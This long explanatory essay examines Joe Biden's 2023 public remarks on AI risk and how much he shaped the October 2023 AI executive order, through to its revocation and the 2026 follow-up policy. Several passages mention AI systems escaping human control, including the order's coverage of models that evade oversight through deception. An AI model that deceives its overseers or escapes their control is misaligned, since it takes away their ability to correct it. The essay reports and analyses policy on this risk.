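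His other numbers don't help much in identifying the group he meant. Correcting 12 to eight suggests he had a particular group in mind, but a week later he remembered convening 13 leaders in AI, and in September he spoke of "10, 12" major figures. The "10, 12" could be the group at the Fairmont, where he sat with eight guests, Newsom and Prabhakar. The 13 could be the group at the May meeting, but only if he was counting many officials along with the four executives.

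Biden may have combined details from several meetings: the room where he saw the ChatGPT demonstration, the scientists from PCAST and the worry expressed by the company chiefs. An unannounced meeting would explain the remark just as well. White House visitor logs could settle the question if they show eight AI scientists arriving on the same day, although the administration left some visitors out of the published logs. Until somebody identifies the group, the remark is good evidence that Biden had heard about loss of control, but it doesn't reliably show who told him.

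He could also have gotten the idea from the news. On May 30, two days before the speech, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement that Altman had signed. It put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

The next day a reporter asked National Security Council spokesman John Kirby whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby said it did, and spoke of both "promise" and "peril". The reporter had attributed the warning to "a dozen experts", according to the Washington Examiner (2023), although hundreds of people had signed it. A dozen is also the number Biden began with in Colorado. This is probably a coincidence, but his staff may have briefed him on the warning before he spoke.

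Biden did not mention extinction in his speech at the academy, though he called climate change "existential" a few sentences before he turned to AI.

### June 8, beside Rishi Sunak

Biden went further a week later at a press conference with the British prime minister, recorded in *Joe Biden Holds a Joint Press Event With Rishi Sunak* (2023). Chris Mason of the BBC asked him why the United States would not sign a full trade agreement with Britain. After a few sentences on trade and critical minerals, Biden talked about AI for nearly three minutes.

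Biden said that the "very architects" of AI were worried about "it getting out of hand". He said AI might cure cancer but could also "do great damage if it's not controlled". He added that some industry leaders were concerned about whether a machine would begin "to think for itself, not need to be programmed". He admitted that this sounded like science fiction, and he called the change "staggering" twice in a row.

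This was the closest Biden came in 2023 to describing loss of control, though it was a layman's description. Developers already train language models without programming each answer, and a machine that thinks for itself is dangerous only if it acts on aims that people do not share and cannot correct. By "controlled" he could also have meant regulated by governments, since he was praising Sunak's plan for an international AI safety meeting that autumn.

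Biden had heard AI discussed twice in the previous 20 minutes. Sunak mentioned the warning from AI's pioneers in his opening statement, and Laura Barrón-López of PBS then asked Sunak about the letter, comparing AI with climate change as "another existential threat". Biden may have brought up AI because others just had. But nobody had asked him about it, and he spent much of his answer to a question about trade on it, which supports the aides who said that the subject interested him.

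Biden's one specific proposal for dealing with deception was to put "watermarks on everything" that AI produced, though he told the audience he was overstating it. A few minutes later, he called global warming the "single-most consequential threat to humanity".

### The California fundraisers

On June 19, eleven days after the press conference, Biden raised money among people who built AI. Boak reported in *Biden delivers remarks on artificial intelligence's risks and opportunities* that one host was Kevin Scott, whose job at Microsoft included running its AI work. If Biden spoke more frankly about AI in private, the fundraiser at Scott's house in Los Gatos would have been a good place to do so.

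Biden doesn't seem to have described the danger in public. *Pool Reports of June 19, 2023* (Earle and Gangitano, 2023) quotes him on democracy, allies, guns and abortion at an event in Los Gatos. At the second event, in Atherton, he praised the law that subsidized American computer chips, but the reporters recorded nothing about AI. Gangitano's notes on the next day's events in Kentfield and San Francisco don't mention AI either.

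Pool reporters write down only selected quotations, so they could have missed a passing remark. The government's subject indexes make this less likely, because they list AI as a topic of *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023) but not of *Remarks at a Campaign Reception in Los Gatos, California* (2023), *Remarks at a Campaign Reception in Atherton, California* (2023) or *Remarks at a Campaign Reception in Kentfield, California* (2023).

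There is a little more doubt about the San Francisco event, where Biden spoke to 21 people from a group called Climate Leaders. Staff moved the reporters out before he took questions, so someone may have asked about AI after they left. But in his formal remarks at all four events, AI evidently wasn't yet part of his case for re-election.

### July to October

On July 21, Biden walked into the Roosevelt Room to announce the voluntary commitments and joked, "I'm the AI." He added that anyone who thought he was Abe Lincoln should blame it on the AI. The rest of the *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered cyber threats, national security, bias, privacy, harm to children and job disruption. Biden spoke of the threats that new technologies "can pose" to democracy, interrupting himself to say that they "don't have to". He said that promises from companies were not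 enough, and that managing the risk would take new laws, regulations and oversight.

Biden spoke in broader terms at the United Nations General Assembly on September 19, saying that AI held "enormous potential and enormous peril", according to Fox Business' *President Biden warns UN to 'make sure' AI does not ‘govern us’* (2023). He wanted governments to make sure that "we govern this technology, not the other way around". This can be read literally as a warning about loss of control, or equally well as an argument for regulation, which was the subject of the surrounding sentences. He also promised to work on AI with other countries, including America's competitors.

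Eight days later, in San Francisco, Biden told the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) that AI presented a "profound risk" if people handled it badly, and added, "we can't kid ourselves".

Biden gave his longest public account of the danger at the signing on October 30. He said AI could help hackers attack the software that society depends on, and he told the Energy Department to make sure that AI systems did not pose chemical, biological or nuclear risks. He spent more time on impostors than on weapons, including his remark about a fake of himself. He also named discrimination in housing and hiring, the loss of privacy, employers who use AI to shortchange workers, and social media that keeps teenagers "glued to their device".

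Biden said his executive order on AI would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. In his next sentence, he described a weaker requirement that companies tell the government about those systems and share test results.

Biden did not repeat the June warnings about machines that think for themselves. He came closest near the end, with a rhetorical line about rights from the Creator that "no creation can take away".

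### The risks he named

This table covers only the words Biden spoke on each occasion, leaving out fact sheets and statements by his staff.

| 2023 | Privacy | Bias | Disinformation | Jobs | National security | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Economy only | Yes | No |
| May 4 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| June 1 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| June 8 | No | No | Hinted | No | Yes | Yes |
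| July 21 | Yes | Yes | Hinted | Yes | Yes | No |
| September 19 | No | No | No | No | No | Hinted |
| October 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Biden hinted at the danger of disinformation when he called for AI content to be labeled or watermarked, and at the danger of losing control of AI in a line of his speech at the United Nations.

Whether Biden mentioned loss of control depended more on how he was speaking than on the month. His longer prepared statements in April, July and October listed much the same risks, while loss of control came up when he was improvising. The idea may have impressed him but been kept out of his speeches by his staff, perhaps because it sounded like science fiction or because the order was mainly about nearer problems. Or it may have impressed him for only about a week, while the extinction statement was in the news. Two remarks are too few to tell which.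 In both, Biden was reporting what experts had told him, and he never said that he expected loss of control to happen.

Biden's list of dangers grew more specific over the year. In April, he mentioned "national security" without giving an example. By October, he was talking about biological weapons and attacks on software. He also still raised the civil rights concerns that had dominated the administration's AI policy before ChatGPT.

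Biden also began to predict faster technological change, in a line he repeated often. In June he said the next 10 years would bring more technological change than the last 50. In July he said this might happen "even in the next few years", and called it "an astounding revelation to me". In October he said "maybe the next 5 years". He gave no source for these numbers, and nobody can measure technological change this precisely.

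### The comparison with social media

Biden's most frequent argument for acting early was that social media had already done harm "without the right safeguards in place", as he told PCAST on April 4. He used nearly the same words in June and July, which suggests that his speechwriters had settled on the line. After the Fairmont meeting, Raw Story put the comparison in a headline, *President Biden visits Bay Area, uses social media as cautionary tale* (2023). Biden clearly implied, but did not quite say, that the government had acted too late on social media.

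Biden's description of the danger drew on his own grievance against social media companies, which predated ChatGPT. In an interview with the *New York Times* editorial board, published in January 2020, he called for the immediate repeal of Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. He was particularly angry with Facebook for carrying claims it knew to be false. In July 2021 he said of social media platforms and false claims about COVID vaccines, "They're killing people." Three days later he said he had meant the people who spread the claims.

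By 2022 Biden was concentrating on children. In that year's State of the Union address, he accused the platforms of conducting a "national experiment" on them for profit. In January 2023 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that both parties should pass laws on privacy, competition and the platforms' legal protection, and he returned to the subject in his State of the Union address the next month. When he began talking about AI in April, he tied it to demands he was already making: limits on collecting personal data, a ban on advertising aimed at children, and a duty to put health and safety first. Reed had worked on similar causes at Common Sense Media.

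The comparison holds in several ways. A few companies introduced both technologies to enormous numbers of people before outsiders could study the effects. Some of the companies were the same, including Meta, which owns Facebook and was one of the seven that made the voluntary commitments in July. The two technologies also spread falsehoods in combination, as Harris had warned that June. By October, Biden had gone beyond the comparison and was saying that AI made social media more addictive, by using teenagers' data to predict what would hold their attention. That is true of the systems that choose what people see in their feeds, though most of those are older than generative AI and different from ChatGPT.

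Biden's social media example fits the more extreme dangers of AI less well. A privacy law might limit what companies learn about a child, but it would do little to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. The example is also too mild for the risk of an AI system escaping human control. Governments can still regulate social media after waiting through 20 years of harm, but they might not get a second chance with such a system.

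Biden treated the harm to teenagers from social media as established, but psychologists disagreed about how large it was. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, for instance, estimated in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. If social media did less damage than Biden thought, the case for acting quickly on AI needs other support.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, took nearly the reverse lesson from social media. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published the week of the press conference with Sunak, he argued that limits on what people may post online had kept expanding under pressure from governments and activists. He expected limits on what AI may say to do the same. He also thought that large AI companies would welcome regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors. (Sunak praised an essay by a leading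 American venture capitalist on stage that day, almost certainly this one.)

Andreessen had a multibillion-dollar interest in avoiding regulation, but the point about competitors deserves an answer, and Biden did not give one. Biden was much friendlier to the AI companies than he had been to Facebook. On October 30 he told their representatives that they had been "incredibly responsible" and thanked them "for educating us".

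### After the order

Biden returned to AI at the end of his last speech to the United Nations, *Address before the 79th United Nations General Assembly* (2024), where he discussed its opportunities and challenges. International Business Times reported in *Biden Warns Of AI 'Risks' During Final Speech To UN General Assembly* that he predicted more technological change in the next two to 10 years than in the past 50, and that he listed the risks as deepfakes, disinformation, "novel pathogens" and bioweapons.

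In his farewell address from the Oval Office on January 15, 2025, Biden called AI the most consequential technology of our time, "perhaps of all time". He hoped it would help end cancer, and he warned of threats to rights, privacy, work and national defense, again without listing loss of control. He also said America, not China, must lead its development.

Biden was more critical of the companies than he had been at the signing 15 months earlier, when he thanked the industry for educating him. Borrowing from Dwight Eisenhower's farewell warning about a military-industrial complex, he warned of the possible rise of a powerful "tech-industrial complex" that could pose real dangers to the country. He complained that social media platforms were giving up on fact-checking and called for the public to hold them accountable. He did not accuse any AI company by name.

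## What Biden's involvement changed in the executive order

Most of the executive order consists of instructions to federal agencies. Biden told the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to address the danger that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He told NIST to write standards for red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's weaknesses before hostile hackers find them. Other sections deal with workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Many of the instructions are loose. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong*, noted that agencies had to "develop tools" and "develop best practices" with little further detail. The order gave AI developers one important new duty, to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government.

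Aides said Biden sped up the order, and the Associated Press credited him with the order's emphasis on fake content. These accounts are fairly good evidence of what he wanted, but much weaker evidence that the order would have been different if he had wanted something else.

### Speed

Zients told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had said, "We can't move at a normal government pace," but didn't specify when Biden said it. Zients was speaking for a story about the signing, when the order was finished and he could boast about its speed.

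Prabhakar's version is better evidence because she gave it in August, before anyone could know when the order would be ready. When the Associated Press asked her for a timeline, in an interview that Fortune carried, she refused to name a date but said, "I will just say fast. And that comes directly from the top." She probably believed this, because saying it publicly would make her look foolish if the work dragged on.

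Biden signed the order about seven months after the ChatGPT demonstration. The European Union had been working on its AI law for more than two years and still hadn't finished, but a president can sign an order without a parliament's agreement. Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit also gave the White House a reason to finish when it did. The summit opened in Britain on November 1, two days after the signing, and Harris, who was going, would have wanted a policy to bring. The summit explains the date better than Biden's instruction does, though the instruction may help explain why his staff had a draft ready by then.

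In the order, Biden wrote that his administration placed the "highest urgency" on governing AI safely, and he gave agencies between 90 and 365 days for most of their tasks. Those deadlines fit Zients's account, but any White House would have wanted the work done before the presidential election, which came a week after the 365-day deadline of October 29, 2024.

### Watermarks and phone scams

According to Boak and O'Brien, the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling and watermarking. His public remarks give this some support, since he called for watermarks early, at the June 8 press conference with Sunak. That was six weeks before AI companies promised to develop them and almost five months before the order. However, his staff may already have been discussing the idea with the companies, in which case he was repeating their proposal.

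The order fell far short of the "watermarks on everything" that Biden asked for in June, and it did not require any company to watermark anything. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to label AI content, detect it and prove where it came from. Commerce then had to write guidance, and the White House budget office had to tell agencies how to label their own material. Prabhakar described the goal modestly that December, saying citizens should be able to know that an image or video from their government is authentic (Fortune, 2023).

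Beginning with a study made sense for technical reasons. In one method of watermarking text, the program secretly sorts the possible words into two halves at each step and favors one of them. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 should come from the favored half, give or take 7. If someone who knows the sorting counts 140, the result is very unlikely to be chance. But a user can weaken the mark by paraphrasing the text, or avoid it by using a program that doesn't add one. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text, and a rule that bound only law-abiding companies would have missed many of the people Biden was worried about.

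Watermarks offer especially little protection against phone scams, because a grandmother can't check a voice on the telephone for one and a scammer would choose software that doesn't add them. The passage in the order closest to Biden's worry encourages the Federal Communications Commission to combat robocalls that use AI. The commission is independent, so he could only encourage it. In February 2024, it ruled that an existing law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. The ruling came after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, which probably did more than the order to speed the decision.

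The staff were also thinking about older people. In her September testimony, Prabhakar listed fraud against "consumers and seniors" in the first of her four categories of risk. She may have included it because the president cared about it, or he may have been worried because she had briefed him.

The case that Biden influenced the order's content is strongest for the watermarking provision, because he argued for watermarks in public without being asked. But nobody has described him adding or strengthening the provision, and the final version was weak.

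### Seventy minutes on October 26

On the Thursday before the signing, Biden met with his aides in the Oval Office to review and finalize the order. Boak and O'Brien reported that the meeting was supposed to last 30 minutes and took 70. It ran long even though a gunman had killed 18 people in Maine the night before, Israel was at war with Hamas, and the House had just chosen a new speaker.

The figures are precise, and Biden's aides could have known them. Nobody reported what Biden asked or whether he changed a word. Reading 20,000 words silently at 250 words a minute, a fairly quick pace, would take 80 minutes, so the group must have worked from a summary or concentrated on particular passages.

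Biden's meetings often ran over. Reed told congressional investigators that the daily intelligence briefing, scheduled for an hour, often took an hour and a half, and that afternoon events "always ran longer" (House Oversight Committee, *Interview of Bruce Reed*, 2025). A 40-minute overrun on a half-hour meeting is large even by these standards, which suggests that Biden took the order seriously, but he seems to have treated many subjects this way.

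White House memos may provide better evidence. Reed said that Biden made many of his decisions from a binder of memos on executive orders and other matters. He could accept, reject or amend his staff's recommendations, and the signed memos then went back to the staff secretary. If the AI order went through this process, a memo should show which choices his staff offered him and what he decided. The public can begin requesting such documents in January 2030 under the Presidential Records Act.

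### The safety-test rule

The reporting rule grew out of the voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them on July 21, and eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September. The companies promised, among other things, to test new models before release and to share information about risks with governments and one another, but the government could not punish a company that broke its promises.

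Prabhakar openly acknowledged the weakness of the commitments. She told the Associated Press in August that competition limits how far any company can go, "with every good intention in the world", and that the government had to do its part. In September she called the commitments a "bridge to regulation". Biden had already said at the July announcement that promises weren't enough.

| | Companies' promises, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
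|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test models before release, partly with outside experts | Report the results of safety tests to the Commerce Department |
| Theft | Protect the model's parameters | Report the protections in place and who holds the parameters |
| AI-made content | Develop watermarks or similar marks | No duty on companies |
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the best on the market | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data |
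| Legal force | None | Binding |

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, so a developer would have to run tens of thousands of such chips for weeks or months. Probably no model on the market when Biden signed the order had used that much computation, so the rule was for the next generation of models.

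The rule's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Trump and Biden had both used it during the pandemic. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explained that companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to disclose details of their training, cybersecurity and safety tests for future large models. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, attributed the order to concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, and contrasted these with the law's defense purpose. That description fits much of the order but not this rule, which covers models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

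The rule's definition of a dangerous model also includes one that could evade "human control or oversight" by deception. The order therefore covers loss of control, although Biden had stopped talking about it in those terms after June. The wording may reflect what he heard from the worried scientists he mentioned that month, but it could just as easily have come from staff or outside experts who knew the subject far better.

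No source ties the reporting rule to Biden himself. Jones, Bloomberg Law, and Boak and O'Brien describe what the order does without saying who proposed this part. At the signing, Biden said companies would have to "prove" their systems safe, but under the rule a company could report a worrying test result and release the model anyway. This suggests he was somewhat unfamiliar with the details. The rule is consistent with his view, stated on April 4, that companies should test products first. That view doesn't explain the choice of a computing threshold or a particular Cold War statute, which are details that lawyers and specialists usually supply.

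### Other reasons for the order

Biden's staff wanted to act on AI anyway. Zients's office was drawing up measures by June, and Axios later reported that Zients and Reed had a special interest in the subject. The order made Reed, as deputy chief of staff for policy, chair of a new White House council to oversee the work. Biden may still have influenced them, since officials often become enthusiastic about what their boss cares about. But by Diamond's account, AI was a West Wing priority before Biden saw ChatGPT in use.

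The political risks were also fairly low. Keegan (2023) noted in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* that some executives had practically begged for regulation and that surveys showed most Americans favored it. Altman had told Congress in May that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". Even a president with no personal curiosity about AI would have noticed that the public and the industry's most famous executive both wanted the government to act.

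The order took the form it did partly because Congress was still in the early stages of debating what to do about AI. A president can't create a licensing agency or a privacy law alone, but he can instruct departments and use powers Congress has already granted. Biden kept asking for legislation throughout the year. If Congress had passed some, he would have had less need for the Defense Production Act.

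Civil rights and labor groups allied with the Democrats also put what Boak and O'Brien called "significant pressure" on the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, which met with officials, wanted to hold "tech billionaires accountable". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the administration's earlier AI principles, worried about police and border agents using facial recognition and drones.

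The groups got much of what they wanted, including sections on workers and on civil rights, but they got less on policing. The order did not ban police from using facial recognition, although Biden asked the attorney general for a report on AI in criminal justice within a year. This looks like the result of bargaining between agencies and interest groups. Buolamwini had apparently told Biden at the Fairmont about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, so he knew about the problem, but there is no sign he intervened to get a stronger rule.

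### RAND and Open Philanthropy

Some critics think outside organizations influenced the text more than Biden did. They have focused on RAND, a research institute that works extensively for the government, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Two weeks before the signing, Lazzaro (2023) summarized a Politico investigation that found Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups with similar backers. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts an AI catastrophe among its main concerns. These articles establish that people with money and strong views about extreme AI risks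 were trying to influence Washington, but not who wrote the order.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Republican, made the charge about the order's text in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee (2024)). Cruz wrote that Matheny had admitted, days before the signing, that RAND had helped the White House with the draft. Citing Politico, he added that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting rule. He also claimed that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023.

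According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two descriptions aren't far apart, because a recommendation can come as proposed text, which a White House office can copy, rewrite or discard. The overlap with the testimony is suggestive, but Prabhakar had told Congress five days earlier that the order was already under way. RAND could have given the White House the same advice months before, or both could have drawn on ideas that AI policy specialists had been discussing all year.

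Cruz's larger theory, that Section 4 was a plan to control speech, is much less convincing. The reporting rule covers a few developers of very large models and is mostly about security. Cruz also used his letter to ask RAND to explain its role "in detail", which suggests that he didn't have the details.

The documents reported in 2026 concern White House staffing and chip exports, not Biden's effect on the executive order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to describe how Matheny, who held senior White House posts until June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University. Both had worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz had also invested in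 Anthropic. Buchanan then worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic later supported.

Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was in government, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his work, not the foundation. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had taken orders only from Biden and the president's senior staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The article reports no reply from RAND and doesn't mention the executive order. It acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

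RAND's involvement is still the best available explanation for some of the technical content of Section 4. It fits the subject matter, and RAND conceded that it had made recommendations. But it is an alternative to Biden's involvement only as an explanation of the wording. Advisers can take a paragraph from a think tank because the president has told them to produce something quickly.

### Prabhakar's part

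TIME suggested in *Arati Prabhakar* that the order "might not have happened" without her, citing the ChatGPT demonstration as the reason. The evidence for this is thin, and Levy, whose account TIME relied on, described events differently. He wrote at the start of his article, which appears in Magzter's *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, that ChatGPT had made the need for faster action "very, very obvious" and that someone had to show this to the president. The job "fell to Prabhakar" because she ran OSTP. If so, another director would probably have given the demonstration in her place.

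TIME also wrote that her work "really started" after the order came out, which doesn't fit well with the idea that she made the order possible. Zients and Reed had more control over the president's time and the drafting. Biden would still have met PCAST, the company chiefs and the group at the Fairmont if he had missed the demonstration.

The case for her influence is stronger if the demonstration is only a small part of it. She co-chaired PCAST, answered Biden's questions on several occasions, and put fake content and fraud at the top of the government's list of risks. Without her, the order might well have had different priorities, but there would very likely still have been an order.

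### The aides as witnesses

Nearly all the evidence about Biden's private conduct comes from people who worked for him, and they had several reasons to describe him as engaged. One is that the order was also their work. Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed* introduces Reed as the man who "oversaw national AI policy" and now heads AI at Common Sense Media, so his reputation depends partly on the order having mattered. Another is that Biden was a candidate. Reed testified that Biden decided to seek re-election in late March or early April 2023, the same weeks in which he saw ChatGPT and met PCAST. Voters worried about Biden's age throughout the campaign, so stories about an 80-year-old fascinated by new technology were useful to him.

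By 2025, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, was investigating Biden's mental decline and the use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, for pardons and other executive actions, according to Jones and Chang (2025), in *Former aide Tanden appears before House committee investigating Biden's mental acuity*. Fox News' *Ex-Biden aide Bruce Reed ignores reporters ahead of cover-up probe interview* described the question as whether aides had used the machine for decisions that Biden wasn't fully aware of.

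Lucas (2025), in *What to Know About Next 2 Biden Aides to Face Questions*, noted that the book *Original Sin*, by the journalists Jake Tapper and Alex Thompson, placed Reed in a "politburo" of advisers who hid the president's decline. Reed answered the committee's questions on August 5, 2025, after a warning that false statements could lead to prosecution. He said he had never heard the word "politburo" used that way before the news stories about the book. He also said that Biden had aged physically but remained "dogged, inquisitive, and relentless", and that to his knowledge nobody had issued an executive order without Biden's approval.

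In the first 85 pages of the transcript, neither side asked about the AI executive order, and Reed mentioned AI only when describing his current job. His testimony is still relevant to the order in a few ways.

He said Biden had questioned staff hard for decades, and traced the habit to an embarrassment in the Senate. As a new senator, Biden attacked a tax break for stripper wells, which are oil or gas wells that produce very little. Russell Long of Louisiana asked whether he had ever seen one, and Biden had no idea what they were. Afterward he overprepared and would "pummel" his advisers with questions to find out what they didn't know. This habit supports the many accounts of Biden asking about AI, but it also makes them less remarkable, since he apparently did the same with prescription drugs and everything else.

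Reed said cabinet meetings were often scripted and weren't for making decisions. The cabinet's two discussions of AI are therefore weak evidence that Biden was shaping policy in those meetings, although Reed added that Biden often departed from the script. Reed was in charge of AI policy as a whole, but he said he stayed out of national security meetings, so he may not have seen how the reporting rule came about.

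Zients's testimony is harder to reconcile with the White House's story. *Biden's chief of staff gave most damning testimony yet in autopen probe* (Washington Examiner, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said Zients had confirmed that Biden's "decision-making slowed" toward the end of the presidency. By this account, meetings that used to take three sessions began to need a fourth, and Biden's memory lapses and verbal stumbles got worse with age. If this account is accurate, a skeptic could argue that the October 26 meeting lasted 70 minutes because Biden was tired and struggling with a complicated document, but there's no evidence of that. Biden signed the order with almost 15 months of his term left, and Zients was reportedly describing the final stretch. Zients also remembered Biden demanding speed.

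The committee's Republicans concluded in October 2025 that officials should treat actions signed by autopen as void where no written record showed Biden's approval. House Oversight Democrats (2025) answered that 14 former officials had given nearly 60 hours of testimony, and called the Republicans' claims and evidence empty. The dispute hardly affects the AI order, because Biden signed it himself in front of an audience. His signature doesn't prove he had mastered the contents, and his unscripted remarks that year suggest only that he remembered the gist of what experts had told him.

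### Revocation and what outlived it

Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other actions. The federal code now has only a short note, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that describes the order in the past tense. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reporting rule permanent but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

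Some of the work survived because agencies had already done it. NIST's guidance stayed available. The government had also set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST and a consortium of 200 organizations to work with it, according to Nover's *Biden preaches AI safety*. Trump's administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". The law firm Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* found continuity with Biden in other areas, such as getting federal agencies to adopt AI faster and rebuilding the American chip industry, though those policies had little to do with what had alarmed him.

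The safety policies started to come back in 2026. In May, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette". On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) gives the order's number and date. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described the order as the administration's attempt to oversee the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models without abandoning its dislike of regulation.

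Under Trump's order, officials drew up a framework for companies to disclose information about their most advanced models and let the government review them before release. An administration official said the framework was complete by August 1, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). The nonprofit sent that request to the Commerce Department on August 7, seeking the framework's full text. Participation is voluntary, as it was for the seven companies that came to Biden's White House in July 2023.
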